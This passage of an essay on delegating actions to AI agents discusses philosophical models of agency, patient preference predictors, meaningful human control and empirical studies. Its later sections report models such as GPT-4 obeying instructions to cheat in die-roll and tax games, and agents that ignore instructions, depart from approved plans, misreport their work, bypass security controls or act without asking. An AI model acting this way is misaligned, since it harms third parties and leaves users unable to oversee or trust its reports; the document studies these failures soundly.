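When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, participants chose this third kind 40% of the time, the one that matched both their decision and their reasons 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. When two advisers recommended the same favoured option, sharing the person's reasons made no detectable difference, so the results don't show that people simply prefer advisers who share their reasons. People seem to have liked hearing the other side in terms they cared about. That would suit someone who wants to weigh advice and not just obey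 it, but the study recorded only which adviser people picked, not whether they thought any harder as a result.

Park and colleagues then described new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates, and let people refuse all three advisers. People no longer preferred the contrary adviser, and no adviser was a clear favourite. They refused all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who could draft a message for them to review, and 38% about who could act on their behalf.

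These choices were hypothetical, and the drafting tasks involved different situations from the rest. The questionnaire also measured general values, so a person might not have chosen the option their "values favoured". But the questions about consulting and acting covered the same six tasks, so the rise from 12% to 38% is easier to interpret. Many people who would take an AI's advice on a task would not let it do the task.

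## When an AI carries out the action: tool, proxy or part of the person

People have reason to be more careful about letting an AI act than letting it advise. Ana can ignore bad advice, but once her assistant has written to the hospital to say she is coming, the hospital expects her.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) contrasts earlier chatbots, which gave people information and left the work to them, with agents that do the work themselves. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), once a user authorises such an agent, it can read information, compare options, fill in forms and carry out a multi-step process inside the user's own accounts. The result looks the same to the hospital as a letter that Ana typed.

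The acceptance could be Ana's own act, done using the assistant, as she might print a page using a printer. It could be the assistant's act but count as hers, as a solicitor's act can count as a client's. Or the assistant could be so much a part of how Ana acts that it makes little sense to ask which of them did it, just as nobody asks whether she or her hand opened the door.

### The assistant as a tool

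People often start a machine and leave it to finish the job. In *Agency in Compound Action*, Ma (2021) argues that someone who has put the kettle on and is standing about is still making tea. Ma also borrows the philosopher Michael Thompson's observation that we readily say a woman is organising the peasantry even while she is taking a nap. The nap is a gap in a longer action that her plan holds together. So Ana can be accepting a job even though she is asleep.

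Jennifer Hornsby, whose work Ma builds on, distinguishes acts in which the person does all the causal work, such as crushing a can underfoot, from acts in which a machine does some of it, such as crushing the can by pulling a lever. Ma argues that printing doesn't fit this division. Nobody can print without a printer, so the printer is part of what printing is, and people can print directly even though a machine does most of the work. Ma adds that other acts could also become direct if people settled on a word for doing them by machine. Having an AI assistant reply might one day be an ordinary way of replying, just as printing is an ordinary way of producing a page.

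The tool model requires Ana to have a goal and to start the assistant to achieve it. The assistant only has to work dependably. In Ma's view, an instrument has no agency of its own and extends its user's agency.

The model no longer fits when the instrument has to make choices that the user left open. A kettle can do only one thing with the water, but an assistant told to accept the job also has to choose a start date, a tone and what to say about the relocation payment. A person could have reasons for or against each choice. Zhang and Varshney observe in *Conceptualizing Agency* that we wouldn't ask a pencil why it moved in a certain way. But the hospital might well ask why the assistant gave up the payment in the letter, and saying that Ana had started the assistant wouldn't answer that question.

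### The assistant as a proxy

In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) explains that a proxy relationship begins with authorisation, in which a principal gives the proxy the power to do something on the principal's behalf. Principals can't give a power they lack, so someone who doesn't own a house can't authorise an estate agent to sell it. The authorisation also limits what the proxy may do. The principal is the author of what the proxy does in the principal's name, but only if the proxy stays within those limits. Other people must also be able to recognise who is acting for whom, as when reporters treat a spokesperson's words as a company's announcement.

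On this account, selling a house through an agent consists of two events, the owner's authorisation and the agent's sale. Each person does their part intentionally, but they may have different reasons. For example, a company has its own reasons for announcing a policy, while its spokesperson announces it because that is what the company authorised. Similarly, Ana could accept the job because of the training even if the assistant sent the letter only because her instruction covered it.

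The principal may also be the author of an act only under a general description. Suppose a company authorises its spokesperson to announce a new policy but doesn't specify the words, and the spokesperson uses insulting ones. The company announced the policy, but it was not the author of the insult. Similarly, Ana accepted the post through her assistant, but whether she also gave up the relocation payment depends on what she authorised.

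*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of legal scholarship, reports Kolt's concern that it may be unclear how much discretion a principal has given an AI agent. Some cases are clear, however. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a user who delegates to an AI agent is exercising her autonomy, and that the agent oversteps if it uses her access to collect training data for its developer.

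Garcia-Godinez would count Ana's assistant as a proxy only if it could have intentions, because a proxy must be able to act intentionally. A proxy must also accept the role, and accepting it creates an obligation. A dog can't be its owner's proxy, because nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. Other writers set a lower standard. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* suggests that when machines such as driverless cars are not moral agents themselves, we can understand them as proxies that make decisions for people.

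Whether an AI system has intentions depends partly on how we define them. Ward and colleagues formally define intention by the reasons for which a system makes its decisions, and argue that researchers can use this definition to infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats agency as having several dimensions, including goal-directedness, long-term planning and acting for reasons, so a system can have more of one than another. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) proposes that the law treat AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making AI systems legal persons.

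But having intentions would not be enough, because an assistant might send the letter intending to secure the post, in Ward's sense, without having accepted a role or taken on an obligation to anyone. A solicitor who ignores a client's instructions breaks an undertaking, whereas an assistant that does so has malfunctioned or has done what its developer trained it to do. Ana's assistant can still be a proxy for some purposes, since she can authorise it and set limits, and the hospital can treat its letter as hers. But Garcia-Godinez describes an action by two participants who have each taken on a role, and here only Ana has done so, which matters most when someone has to take the blame.

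People can't do everything through a proxy. Ma quotes the legal theorist Sanford Kadish, who points out that nobody can escape from prison, or be drunk and disorderly, through another person. Wanting a job may also be something Ana can't do through a proxy, even though she can have someone else accept the job for her.

### The assistant as part of Ana

Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, argues that AI extends human agency and is neither just a tool nor like a human being. He compares AI with other technologies, using the philosopher Don Ihde's distinctions between ways we relate to technology. Glasses become part of how we see, whereas we have to read and interpret a thermometer. Some technologies seem like another being, and others work unnoticed in the background. Noller thinks that none of these relationships quite fits AI, because people are involved in how it works, for instance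 by writing texts that developers use to train it.

Noller argues that purposes connect people with AI, because an AI system always gets its purposes from outside, and ultimately from autonomous human beings. In his view, AI extends people's agency when they integrate it into their lives in a way that keeps it "transparent" to the purposes they have set themselves. It can then enlarge their will and judgement as well as their intelligence. He accepts that improper use can restrict people's agency instead.

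This model suits some uses of AI well. Ma quotes Daniel Dennett's description of laboratory workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical arms and can feel the weight and slipperiness of the containers through the metal fingers. An assistant that completes Ana's sentences as she types, and whose suggestions she corrects without stopping to think, might become an AI-extender in much the same way.

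The model is harder to apply while Ana is asleep, because she can't adjust what the assistant does as she would adjust her hand. Noller could reply that the assistant still serves her purposes. But much of his argument concerns people in general. He points out that people produced the data and designed the algorithms, and both reflect human purposes. The same is true of the hospital's own AI, so these facts can't show that the acceptance belongs to Ana in particular. We would have to know whether the assistant was serving her purposes or its developer's.

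The model also makes it hard to say that the assistant overstepped, because a proxy can exceed the authority it was given but a person's own hand can't. If the assistant is part of Ana, then she gave up the relocation payment herself, by a slip like saying the wrong word. That seems unfair to her, since she never considered the payment, and it benefits the company that made the assistant by treating the mistake as hers.

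*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes what it calls symbiotic agency, in which a system is something between a proxy and an extension. The system acts for a principal within authorised limits, but its mandate continues after any single task and it keeps track of the principal's situation. Such an assistant could adjust to changes in Ana's life and still be separate enough from her to exceed its mandate.

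### Learning from the log what one has done

Ana has to read the assistant's log in the morning to find out that she has accepted a job. But practical knowledge, in Anscombe's sense, doesn't depend on observation, so it seems she did not accept the job intentionally.

Zhang and Varshney develop this worry with the example of a man sketching a robot. He knows that he is drawing it, and why, without watching his hand. Then he has an AI tool produce the robot's arm. If someone asks why he shaded it that way, he might say that he doesn't know and "that's just how the AI rendered it". If he had used watercolour, which also behaves unpredictably, he could have explained the result by describing his technique. A technical account of the AI might not help him in the same way, because even if he could follow the process, it might not connect the shading with what he was trying to draw. Zhang and Varshney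 conclude that using the tool has reduced his practical knowledge.

But needing to observe the result can't be enough to make an act unintentional. An architect has to visit the site to find out whether the builders have put the windows in. Anscombe considers a more extreme case, in which someone directs a building project they can't see, purely by giving orders, and she regards the director's knowledge as practical. However, the workers may have gone home. John McDowell, whom Ozaltun quotes in a study of this passage, holds that the director has this knowledge only if what they say is happening is happening. Ozaltun argues that the passage is consistent with Anscombe's claim that "I do what happens". On McDowell's reading, Ana can have known what she was doing if the assistant carried out her instruction, but not if the network failed and it sent nothing.

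Another of Anscombe's examples helps explain what Ana is doing when she reads the log. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. An architect checks a building against a plan the way the man checks his basket against his list. Ana can do the same if her instruction settled what the assistant should do. Otherwise she is more like someone reading the detective's record to find out what happened.

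A commander also learns many details by observation, but can rely on other people to explain them. Zhang and Varshney give the example of a ship's crew in a storm. The captain doesn't need to watch every rope to know that they are heading for a safe harbour. The sailors may not know the captain's whole plan, but they can explain what they are doing by referring to it. The philosopher Ben Laurence calls this epistemic deferment, where people who can't fully explain their own part in a shared action rely on someone in the group who can.

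Zhang and Varshney deny that we can defer to an AI in this way. In their view, shared action requires participants to recognise one another as conscious subjects, and AI systems aren't conscious. So if a playwright replaces an actor with an AI voice, the playwright and the AI are not putting on a play together, however well the voice reads the lines.

This objection is less damaging for Ana than for the sailors, because her position is more like the captain's. She knows what the letter was for without the assistant telling her, and needs help only with the details. But the captain can refer a question about a knot to the sailor who tied it, whereas on Zhang and Varshney's view Ana can't refer a question about the relocation payment to anyone.

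However, consciousness may not be the important difference. The captain needs a true account of why the sailor tied the knot that way. If the assistant could reliably identify which of Ana's wishes led it to write a sentence, she would have the explanation she needs, whether or not the assistant was conscious. A plausible explanation is not enough, because it might be unrelated to what produced the sentence. Zhang and Varshney also suggest that people learn every step of a task before they automate it, so that they know what they are handing over and where the AI could go wrong.

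### From dictating a letter to "run my career"

Suppose Ana dictates the letter word for word. She intentionally accepts this job, thanks the ward manager and proposes a start date. The tool model fits, and she only has to check that the letter was sent.

If the assistant drafts the letter and she approves it, she still intentionally accepts this job, because she approves the letter in order to accept it. But she intentionally proposes the start date only if she noticed it. Approval is therefore weak evidence that someone intended everything in a document. A person who approves forty drafts in an hour may intend little more than to get through them.

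Now suppose the hospital has offered Ana the job but not yet confirmed the pay. Before going to bed, she tells the assistant to accept if the pay is above a certain figure. The hospital confirms a higher figure at one in the morning, and the assistant accepts at two. Ana doesn't yet know that the condition has been met, but she chose this job for reasons she can give, and left open only a fact that the assistant could check. She accepts the job intentionally, just as someone who leaves a maximum bid with an auctioneer buys a painting intentionally, even if they don't hear about the purchase until the next day.

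The answer changes if her instruction doesn't mention a particular post. Suppose she leaves the AI a standing instruction to accept any post that meets her conditions on training, pay and distance, and it accepts one at a hospital she has never heard of. She has intentionally accepted a post of that kind, but not this post, just as Garcia-Godinez's company was the author of the announcement but not of its exact words. If a friend asks why she chose that hospital over another nearby, she has to check the log to answer.

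At this point the act stops being intentional under the description "accepting this job", because Ana no longer has this job in mind. Her being asleep and the assistant sending the letter don't explain the change, since both were also true when she set a condition on one particular offer. Hadisi might object that actions are intentional to different degrees, and that a few well-chosen conditions could reflect most of what she cares about. That is a good reason to say that she largely governs the result, but she can do so without intending to accept this particular job.

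If Ana tells the assistant to run her career, she may not even be intentionally accepting a job, since it might equally have asked for a promotion or enrolled her on a course. Anscombe noticed that we say someone is going to London in order to make an uncle change his will, but not that they are already making him change it, because the journey is only a small step towards a result they can't take for granted. Similarly, Ana could say that she set up the assistant in order to have a better career, but that wouldn't mean she was accepting a job last night. The woman who naps while organising the peasantry has a plan to return to when she wakes, whereas Ana has left the planning to the assistant.

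Ma thinks a proxy exercises deeper agency when working out how to achieve an end than when following step-by-step instructions. By that standard, if the assistant has any agency, it exercises much more when it runs Ana's career than when it sends a letter she dictated.

*Artificial Id* (2026) discusses systems that choose their next action under a standing purpose, without a current request. If such a system holds a user's login details, that doesn't show that the user authorised a particular act. The paper recommends keeping a record that links each act to the part of the user's delegation that covers it. Such a record would help Ana find out whether the assistant had exceeded its mandate, but a mandate to run her career could cover almost anything.

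Ana might read the log and be delighted with the job. That wouldn't mean she had intentionally accepted it, although she could now intentionally keep it. Giving the assistant such a broad instruction may still have been sensible. Chai and Railton argue that systems with some agency can give their users capacities that passive systems can't, and Ana may want a good job without minding much which one. But she then governs only the arrangement, not the particular choices, and only while she can change it.

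### Acting for someone who can't give instructions

Some people can't give anyone instructions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose cardiac arrest left her with severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her relatives disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

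In such cases, relatives usually try to make a substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Relatives often misjudge what the patient would have chosen, and according to Earp and colleagues, they do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

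Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use population surveys to estimate a patient's preferences from facts such as age and sex. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, gives a simplified example. If 90% of unmarried 34-year-old men with a college degree prefer one treatment to another, the system predicts with 90% confidence that a patient who fits this description does too.

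One objection is that a correct prediction may have nothing to do with the patient's reasons. Sharadin illustrates this with a use of predictors that nobody defends. A patient has left instructions refusing palliative care in exactly these circumstances, but the hospital provides it because 99.94% of similar people would want it. The patient seems to have a complaint, even though the hospital might be more likely to give them what they really want, since people can be wrong about their own preferences. Sharadin compares this with the reluctance of American courts to hold a bus company liable for an accident involving a blue bus merely because it runs 99% of the blue buses in the city.

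Perhaps the complaint is that the hospital treats the patient's preference as a result of belonging to a group, when people can form and revise their preferences for reasons. Sharadin is more tempted to think there is no real problem. He imagines a guest who learns that listeners to a radio network tend to prefer wine to ale, and so takes wine to a host who listens to it. The host might feel insulted if the guest mentioned only the radio network. But the guest is only using a statistic to predict what the host would like. The guest needn't think that the host likes wine because of the network, or that the host never made a considered choice.

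That deals with the apparent insult, but critics can make a stricter demand. Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Stephen John the view that decisions for a patient should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have taken into account. Partly in response to such criticisms, they proposed a personalised predictor, a language model that would be further trained on material such as the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. Its prediction for S could then differ from its prediction for most women her age.

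In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss an early prototype of a similar system. Its developers reported accuracy of up to 70.6%, which they said equals or exceeds typical estimates for human surrogates. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had objected that a language model can't understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences, and that respecting the patient's autonomy requires this understanding.

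Earp and colleagues reply that we don't expect as much of relatives. A relative who has recently talked with a patient may correctly report what the patient wanted without knowing why. Many patients find it hard to explain their own preferences. A language model could also cite evidence for its prediction, such as an old email in which the patient, saddened that a stroke had left a friend's father unable to communicate, said he wouldn't want to be kept alive in that condition. The family and doctors could then judge how much weight to give the email.

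This is a good reply to anyone who expects more of a predictor than of a relative. The email also partly meets John's demand. If the family bases its decision on what the patient wrote, it is responding to something the patient cared about, however the system reached its prediction. The family would not be doing that if it relied only on the system's accuracy rate.

But the reply doesn't show that the patient made the decision. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* distinguishes a reconstruction of someone's likely preferences from a preference they have formed, reflected on and authorised others to use. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two ways of understanding autonomy: as decisions fitting the patient's preferences, and as patients making their own decisions. An accurate predictor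 can serve the first kind of autonomy, but neither a predictor nor a relative can provide the second.

None of the three models makes the choice S's own act. She didn't start the system or authorise anyone to act for her, and she has no present purposes for it to extend. If she had agreed beforehand to let a predictor guide her doctors, it could have been her proxy in the looser sense. Earp and colleagues want people to decide this in advance where possible, and to choose what data a predictor may use. This would also help with the objection in Mainz's *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* (2022) that people may have preferences about how others predict their preferences. Someone might want doctors to ask her husband but not to search her old social media posts.

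The case for using a predictor is strongest when nobody can ask the patient. Ana's assistant could have waited a few hours for her to wake up and asked her. That makes the case for acting on its prediction weaker, even if it was almost certain that she would take the job, and even if it becomes much better at predicting her choices than the prototype is at predicting patients' choices.

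## How much control a person keeps through instructions and oversight

Ana could have given her assistant more careful instructions before she went to bed, or told it to hold the letter until she had read it. Instructions and oversight are the main ways people control acts they don't perform themselves. Ana's wish to live near her mother governs the acceptance if it would have led the assistant to turn down a post four hours away, but not if the assistant would have taken any well-paid post and this one happened to be close. So to find out how much control she kept, we have to ask what the assistant would have done if her reasons had been different.

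### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers worked out an account of this kind of control in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input after someone launches them. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers one and also applies it to driverless cars.

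Some argue that control requires more than having a person "in the loop". Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but doesn't know enough to decide whether to press it. Someone else may have real influence over a system but misunderstand what it can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions for guidance control, which are that the mechanism behind an act responds to reasons and that it is the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza mostly had in mind mechanisms inside one person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines as part of the mechanism too. They call their version of the first condition "tracking" and their version of the second "tracing".

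A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software lies between the person and the result. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer goes on to win this year's final too, so the fan's belief is true, and the fan had good grounds for it. But the fan would have believed it even if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore also requires, for knowledge, that the person wouldn't hold the belief if it were false and would hold it if it were true.

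A system has to track facts as well as reasons. A weapon must correctly detect whether children are near a target, and it must also change its behavior when the commander's reasons change. Ana's assistant could do one of these without the other. It might have information on every hospital's plans but give no weight to her mother. It might also have an accurate record of what she cares about but rely on last month's vacancies.

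Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also that others may fairly blame them for those effects. The same person must meet both parts. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, then nobody meets the condition.

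A person can have this understanding well before the act. A drunk driver can't control the car properly, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who will rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system should find out beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. The system's designers should make it feasible to check this.

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about how close to the act a person must make the decision. Peter Asaro thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Wood (2025) likewise argues that limits people set in advance can preserve clear responsibility and control without live oversight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can keep control from a distance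 in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding they need. On this view, Ana doesn't lose control just by falling asleep, but she may lose it if she never found out how the assistant handles unexpected events.

### Whose reasons the system tracks

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. A driverless car, for example, should follow the traffic laws rather than its passenger's private interpretation of them. The reasons also needn't be good. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war is in control of it and is therefore to blame.

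This makes it difficult to use the theory to assess a user's autonomy. Suppose Ana's assistant favours hospitals that pay its developer, and the developer planned this and accepts the blame for it. The assistant tracks the developer's reasons, and we can trace its behaviour to people who understand it. It is therefore under meaningful human control, even though Ana does not have that control. To judge her autonomy, we have to apply both conditions to her by asking whether the assistant responds to her reasons and whether she understands the process she has started.

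We also have to decide which of a person's reasons an AI assistant should track. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski 2025) discusses Veluwenkamp's proposal that systems should track normative reasons and ignore merely motivating ones. That would explain why a driverless car should refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But suppose a gambling addict tells the car to drive to a casino, planning to gamble away a child's college fund. The plan is terrible, but many people would think it wrong for the car to refuse. One solution is to limit what the car considers, so that it stays on the road but doesn't evaluate its passenger's choice of destination.

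Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest ranking reasons by how closely they bear on what the system is doing at the moment. An automated car would act on the most immediate reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy feels like driving, so the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her wish to drive now conflicts with safety. An assistant could use the same rule to hold Ana to a resolution never to make big decisions when she is tired. She might be grateful or feel overruled, depending largely on whether she had asked the assistant to do this.

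### When reasons don't settle the choice

An assistant could track all of Ana's reasons perfectly and still not find a best option. Raz believed that people usually have several options that reason permits and none that it requires. His example is someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Suppose neither career is better. They don't seem exactly equal in value either, because then slightly higher pay for lawyers would settle the choice, and it plainly wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination", and more information or computing power would not remove it.

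Ana's choice between intensive-care training and living near her mother could easily be like this. If the assistant has to act anyway, something other than her reasons must determine what it chooses. Scoring the options with numbers also tends to hide the problem. The assistant might give the new post 0.71 and her present one 0.70, and the new post would look better to her. Kozlovski imagines an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Somebody could weight every consideration and calculate the best response, but they would have made up the weights.

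Explanations don't solve the problem. If an AI meal planner chooses a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess", it has given a reason for the banana but hasn't explained why creaminess outweighed the pear's sweetness, and perhaps nothing made it do so. This hardly matters when the choice is between desserts, but if a system recommends giving an organ to one patient when another has an equally defensible claim, the doctor has to be able to say what trade-off the system made.

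Some philosophers think these cases arise because a standard such as "best for Ana" is vague, and that we can resolve them by choosing one reasonable way to make the standard precise. But whoever chooses the precise standard also makes the decision. A developer who sets one weighting for everybody could push thousands of users the same way on choices that their own reasons left open.

Ruth Chang thinks people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason for it. Ana might commit herself to being an intensive-care nurse, and the training would then count for more. Chang also thinks people shape who they are through these commitments. If she is right, an assistant that picks for Ana may get her a good job but takes away a chance to decide what kind of life she wants.

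An assistant could avoid this by declining to recommend anything when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, or by returning the choice to the person. But if Raz is right about how common such choices are, it would interrupt people very often. It seems sensible to let it pick between two equally suitable trains, and to leave Ana the choices that would shape her life or be hard to undo. She could still deliberately hand over one of those, as people sometimes toss a coin, but she would need to know that her reasons didn't settle it. The assistant could help by ranking the options again with slightly different weights and telling her if the top option changes. A change could also mean that the assistant was unsure what her weights were, but then it should ask her anyway.

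### Vague instructions and dishonesty

People can also keep an instruction vague to get a result they would rather not ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the basic task, people watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported each result, and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

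In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported die rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Some gave the machine a rule for each possible roll. Others chose whether it should learn from past reports that were honest, partly dishonest, or all sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half of those who could use a machine did so. In a third, 390 people wrote instructions in plain language.

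| Way of reporting | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Enter each result | 95% |
| Rules | Say what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Choose the reports the machine learns from | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |
| Plain language | Write an instruction | About 75% |

The first four rates barely differed between the first two studies. The researchers had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules. Someone who writes "if the roll is one, report six" has to spell out the lie, so vagueness can't explain the drop. Delegating seems to make cheating easier even with explicit instructions, and much easier with vague ones.

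The 15% figure needs some care because it includes only people who turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Moving it one notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The dial itself may also have made profit look like a legitimate goal, since the researchers offered it as an option. This is harder to rule out, because they got similar results with different labels on the dial, but those labels mentioned profit too.

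Money was probably the motivating reason for everyone who cheated, but the dial gave them a different way to describe what they were doing. People who wrote a rule have to admit, if asked why the machine reported a six after a one, that they told it to, but people who set the dial can say that they asked for profit and the machine did the rest, much as Anscombe's man at the pump says he was only doing his job.

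Vague instructions don't always reduce a person's control over the result. When people wanted money, the machine tracked that reason very well. But the tracing condition requires people to think about what they have set in motion, and the dial made it easier for them not to. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vagueness reduces the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. This is plausible, although their questions about guilt and similar feelings produced no clear pattern.

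### Agents that obey and agents that refuse

The researchers then gave the plain-language instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 human agents, who could earn a bonus by following them. Both nearly always obeyed honest instructions. But when told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

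Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax game. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, human agents complied in 26% of cases and the machine in 61%. Both declared the full income in 35% of cases. The human agents differed mainly in how often they compromised by hiding only part of the income, which they did in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for the machine.

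People didn't ask machines to cheat much more than they asked humans to. The die-roll task showed no clear difference, and in the tax game people intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for humans. So with plain-language instructions, the agents' behaviour differed far more than the requests did.

The researchers also tested three warnings on four models. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and one prohibited it. Each warning was placed either in the system-level instructions, which developers commonly use to steer a model, or at the end of the user's message. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Any warning made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three models still mostly cheated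 unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message, which was also the most effective method in the tax game. This method is hard to use widely because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and explicitly forbid it.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates don't measure how assistants behave in late 2026. The findings about people are likely to last longer, because the machines in the first two studies were simple programs and the researchers measured how people instructed them.

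An obedient machine gives its principal more control than a person with scruples does, but it never prompts the principal to reconsider their reasons. A human agent who refuses to cheat at the Red Cross's expense protects the charity and may also make the principal ask whether they really want to act on their reason for cheating.

### What people want to keep for themselves

In both plain-language studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. But reporting die rolls is a narrow task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 tasks, such as booking travel, managing money and coping with distress. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life.

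The researchers asked people how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. People wanted it to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was highest for travel (2.40), lower for work (1.96), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). People wanted no automation in 31.8% of cases involving mental health, compared with 10.4% of those involving travel.

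People who trusted the AI agent more wanted it to do more, and this was by far the strongest association. Those who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted it to do somewhat less. Privacy worries made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. These results fit the idea that people keep some tasks because doing them matters to them, not only because they fear mistakes.

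Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work but a person stays involved or has the final say. One participant wanted an assistant to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Of 2,156 usable written answers about how the AI should work, 66.2% included a request for help or collaboration, 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, and 25.6% included both.

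Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept the right to review, approve or make the final decision. Other people may have taken that right for granted, not wanted it or not thought about it, so an assistant shouldn't treat silence about approval as permission to go ahead. The sample also leaned towards people who liked AI (61.9% had a positive view of it), so the wider public may want to keep more control.

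### How supervision fails in practice

People who keep the final say can still lose control if they don't know what the system is doing. *Babysitting AI Agents* looked for complaints about delegation in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI, several of them devoted to coding. A language model that the researchers had checked against human judgements found 4,367 posts describing a total of 6,623 failures of 23 kinds.

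In 13.0% of these failures, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. In 11.5% it departed from the expected course of action, such as a plan the user had approved, and in 10.3% it misreported what it had done. One user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Instructions, approval and later checks can each fail, and if the agent's report is false, the user may not find out that it ignored an instruction or departed from the plan.

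Complaints on Reddit don't show how often agents fail, so the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read scenarios illustrating five kinds of failure, and rated how serious each kind was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious kinds as harder to notice (rank correlation -0.61). The serious, hard-to-notice kinds included bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without asking. Users rated asking for unnecessary permission only 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness. Reddit users also complained about it less often, with 81 complaints about needless questions and 276 about acting without asking.

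Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and they judged short scenarios. Their ratings show what users expect to miss, which may differ from what they actually miss. People also can't report a failure they never noticed, and they forget many that they did notice. When asked to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one.

People who had experienced a failure most often suggested changing their instructions as a long-term remedy (36% of suggestions). This can help if the instructions were unclear, but not if the agent ignores them. Limiting what the agent can do is safer. If Ana tells her assistant not to send anything, she depends on it to obey, but if it has no access to her email account, it can't send the letter from there. The paper also recommends showing users a preview before the agent starts and independent evidence afterwards, such as screenshots.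 In the morning, Ana should be able to read the letter itself as well as the assistant's summary.

### Asking, guessing and refusing

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that developers sort an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. For example, a system that coordinates hospital discharges may read a patient's chart by itself and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but may never sign a discharge order. Under the proposal, developers must also specify when the agent should stop trying and return control to a person. Arora and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal on real systems. Ana could make a similar list, letting her assistant search for jobs freely and draft replies, but never resign from her current job on her behalf.

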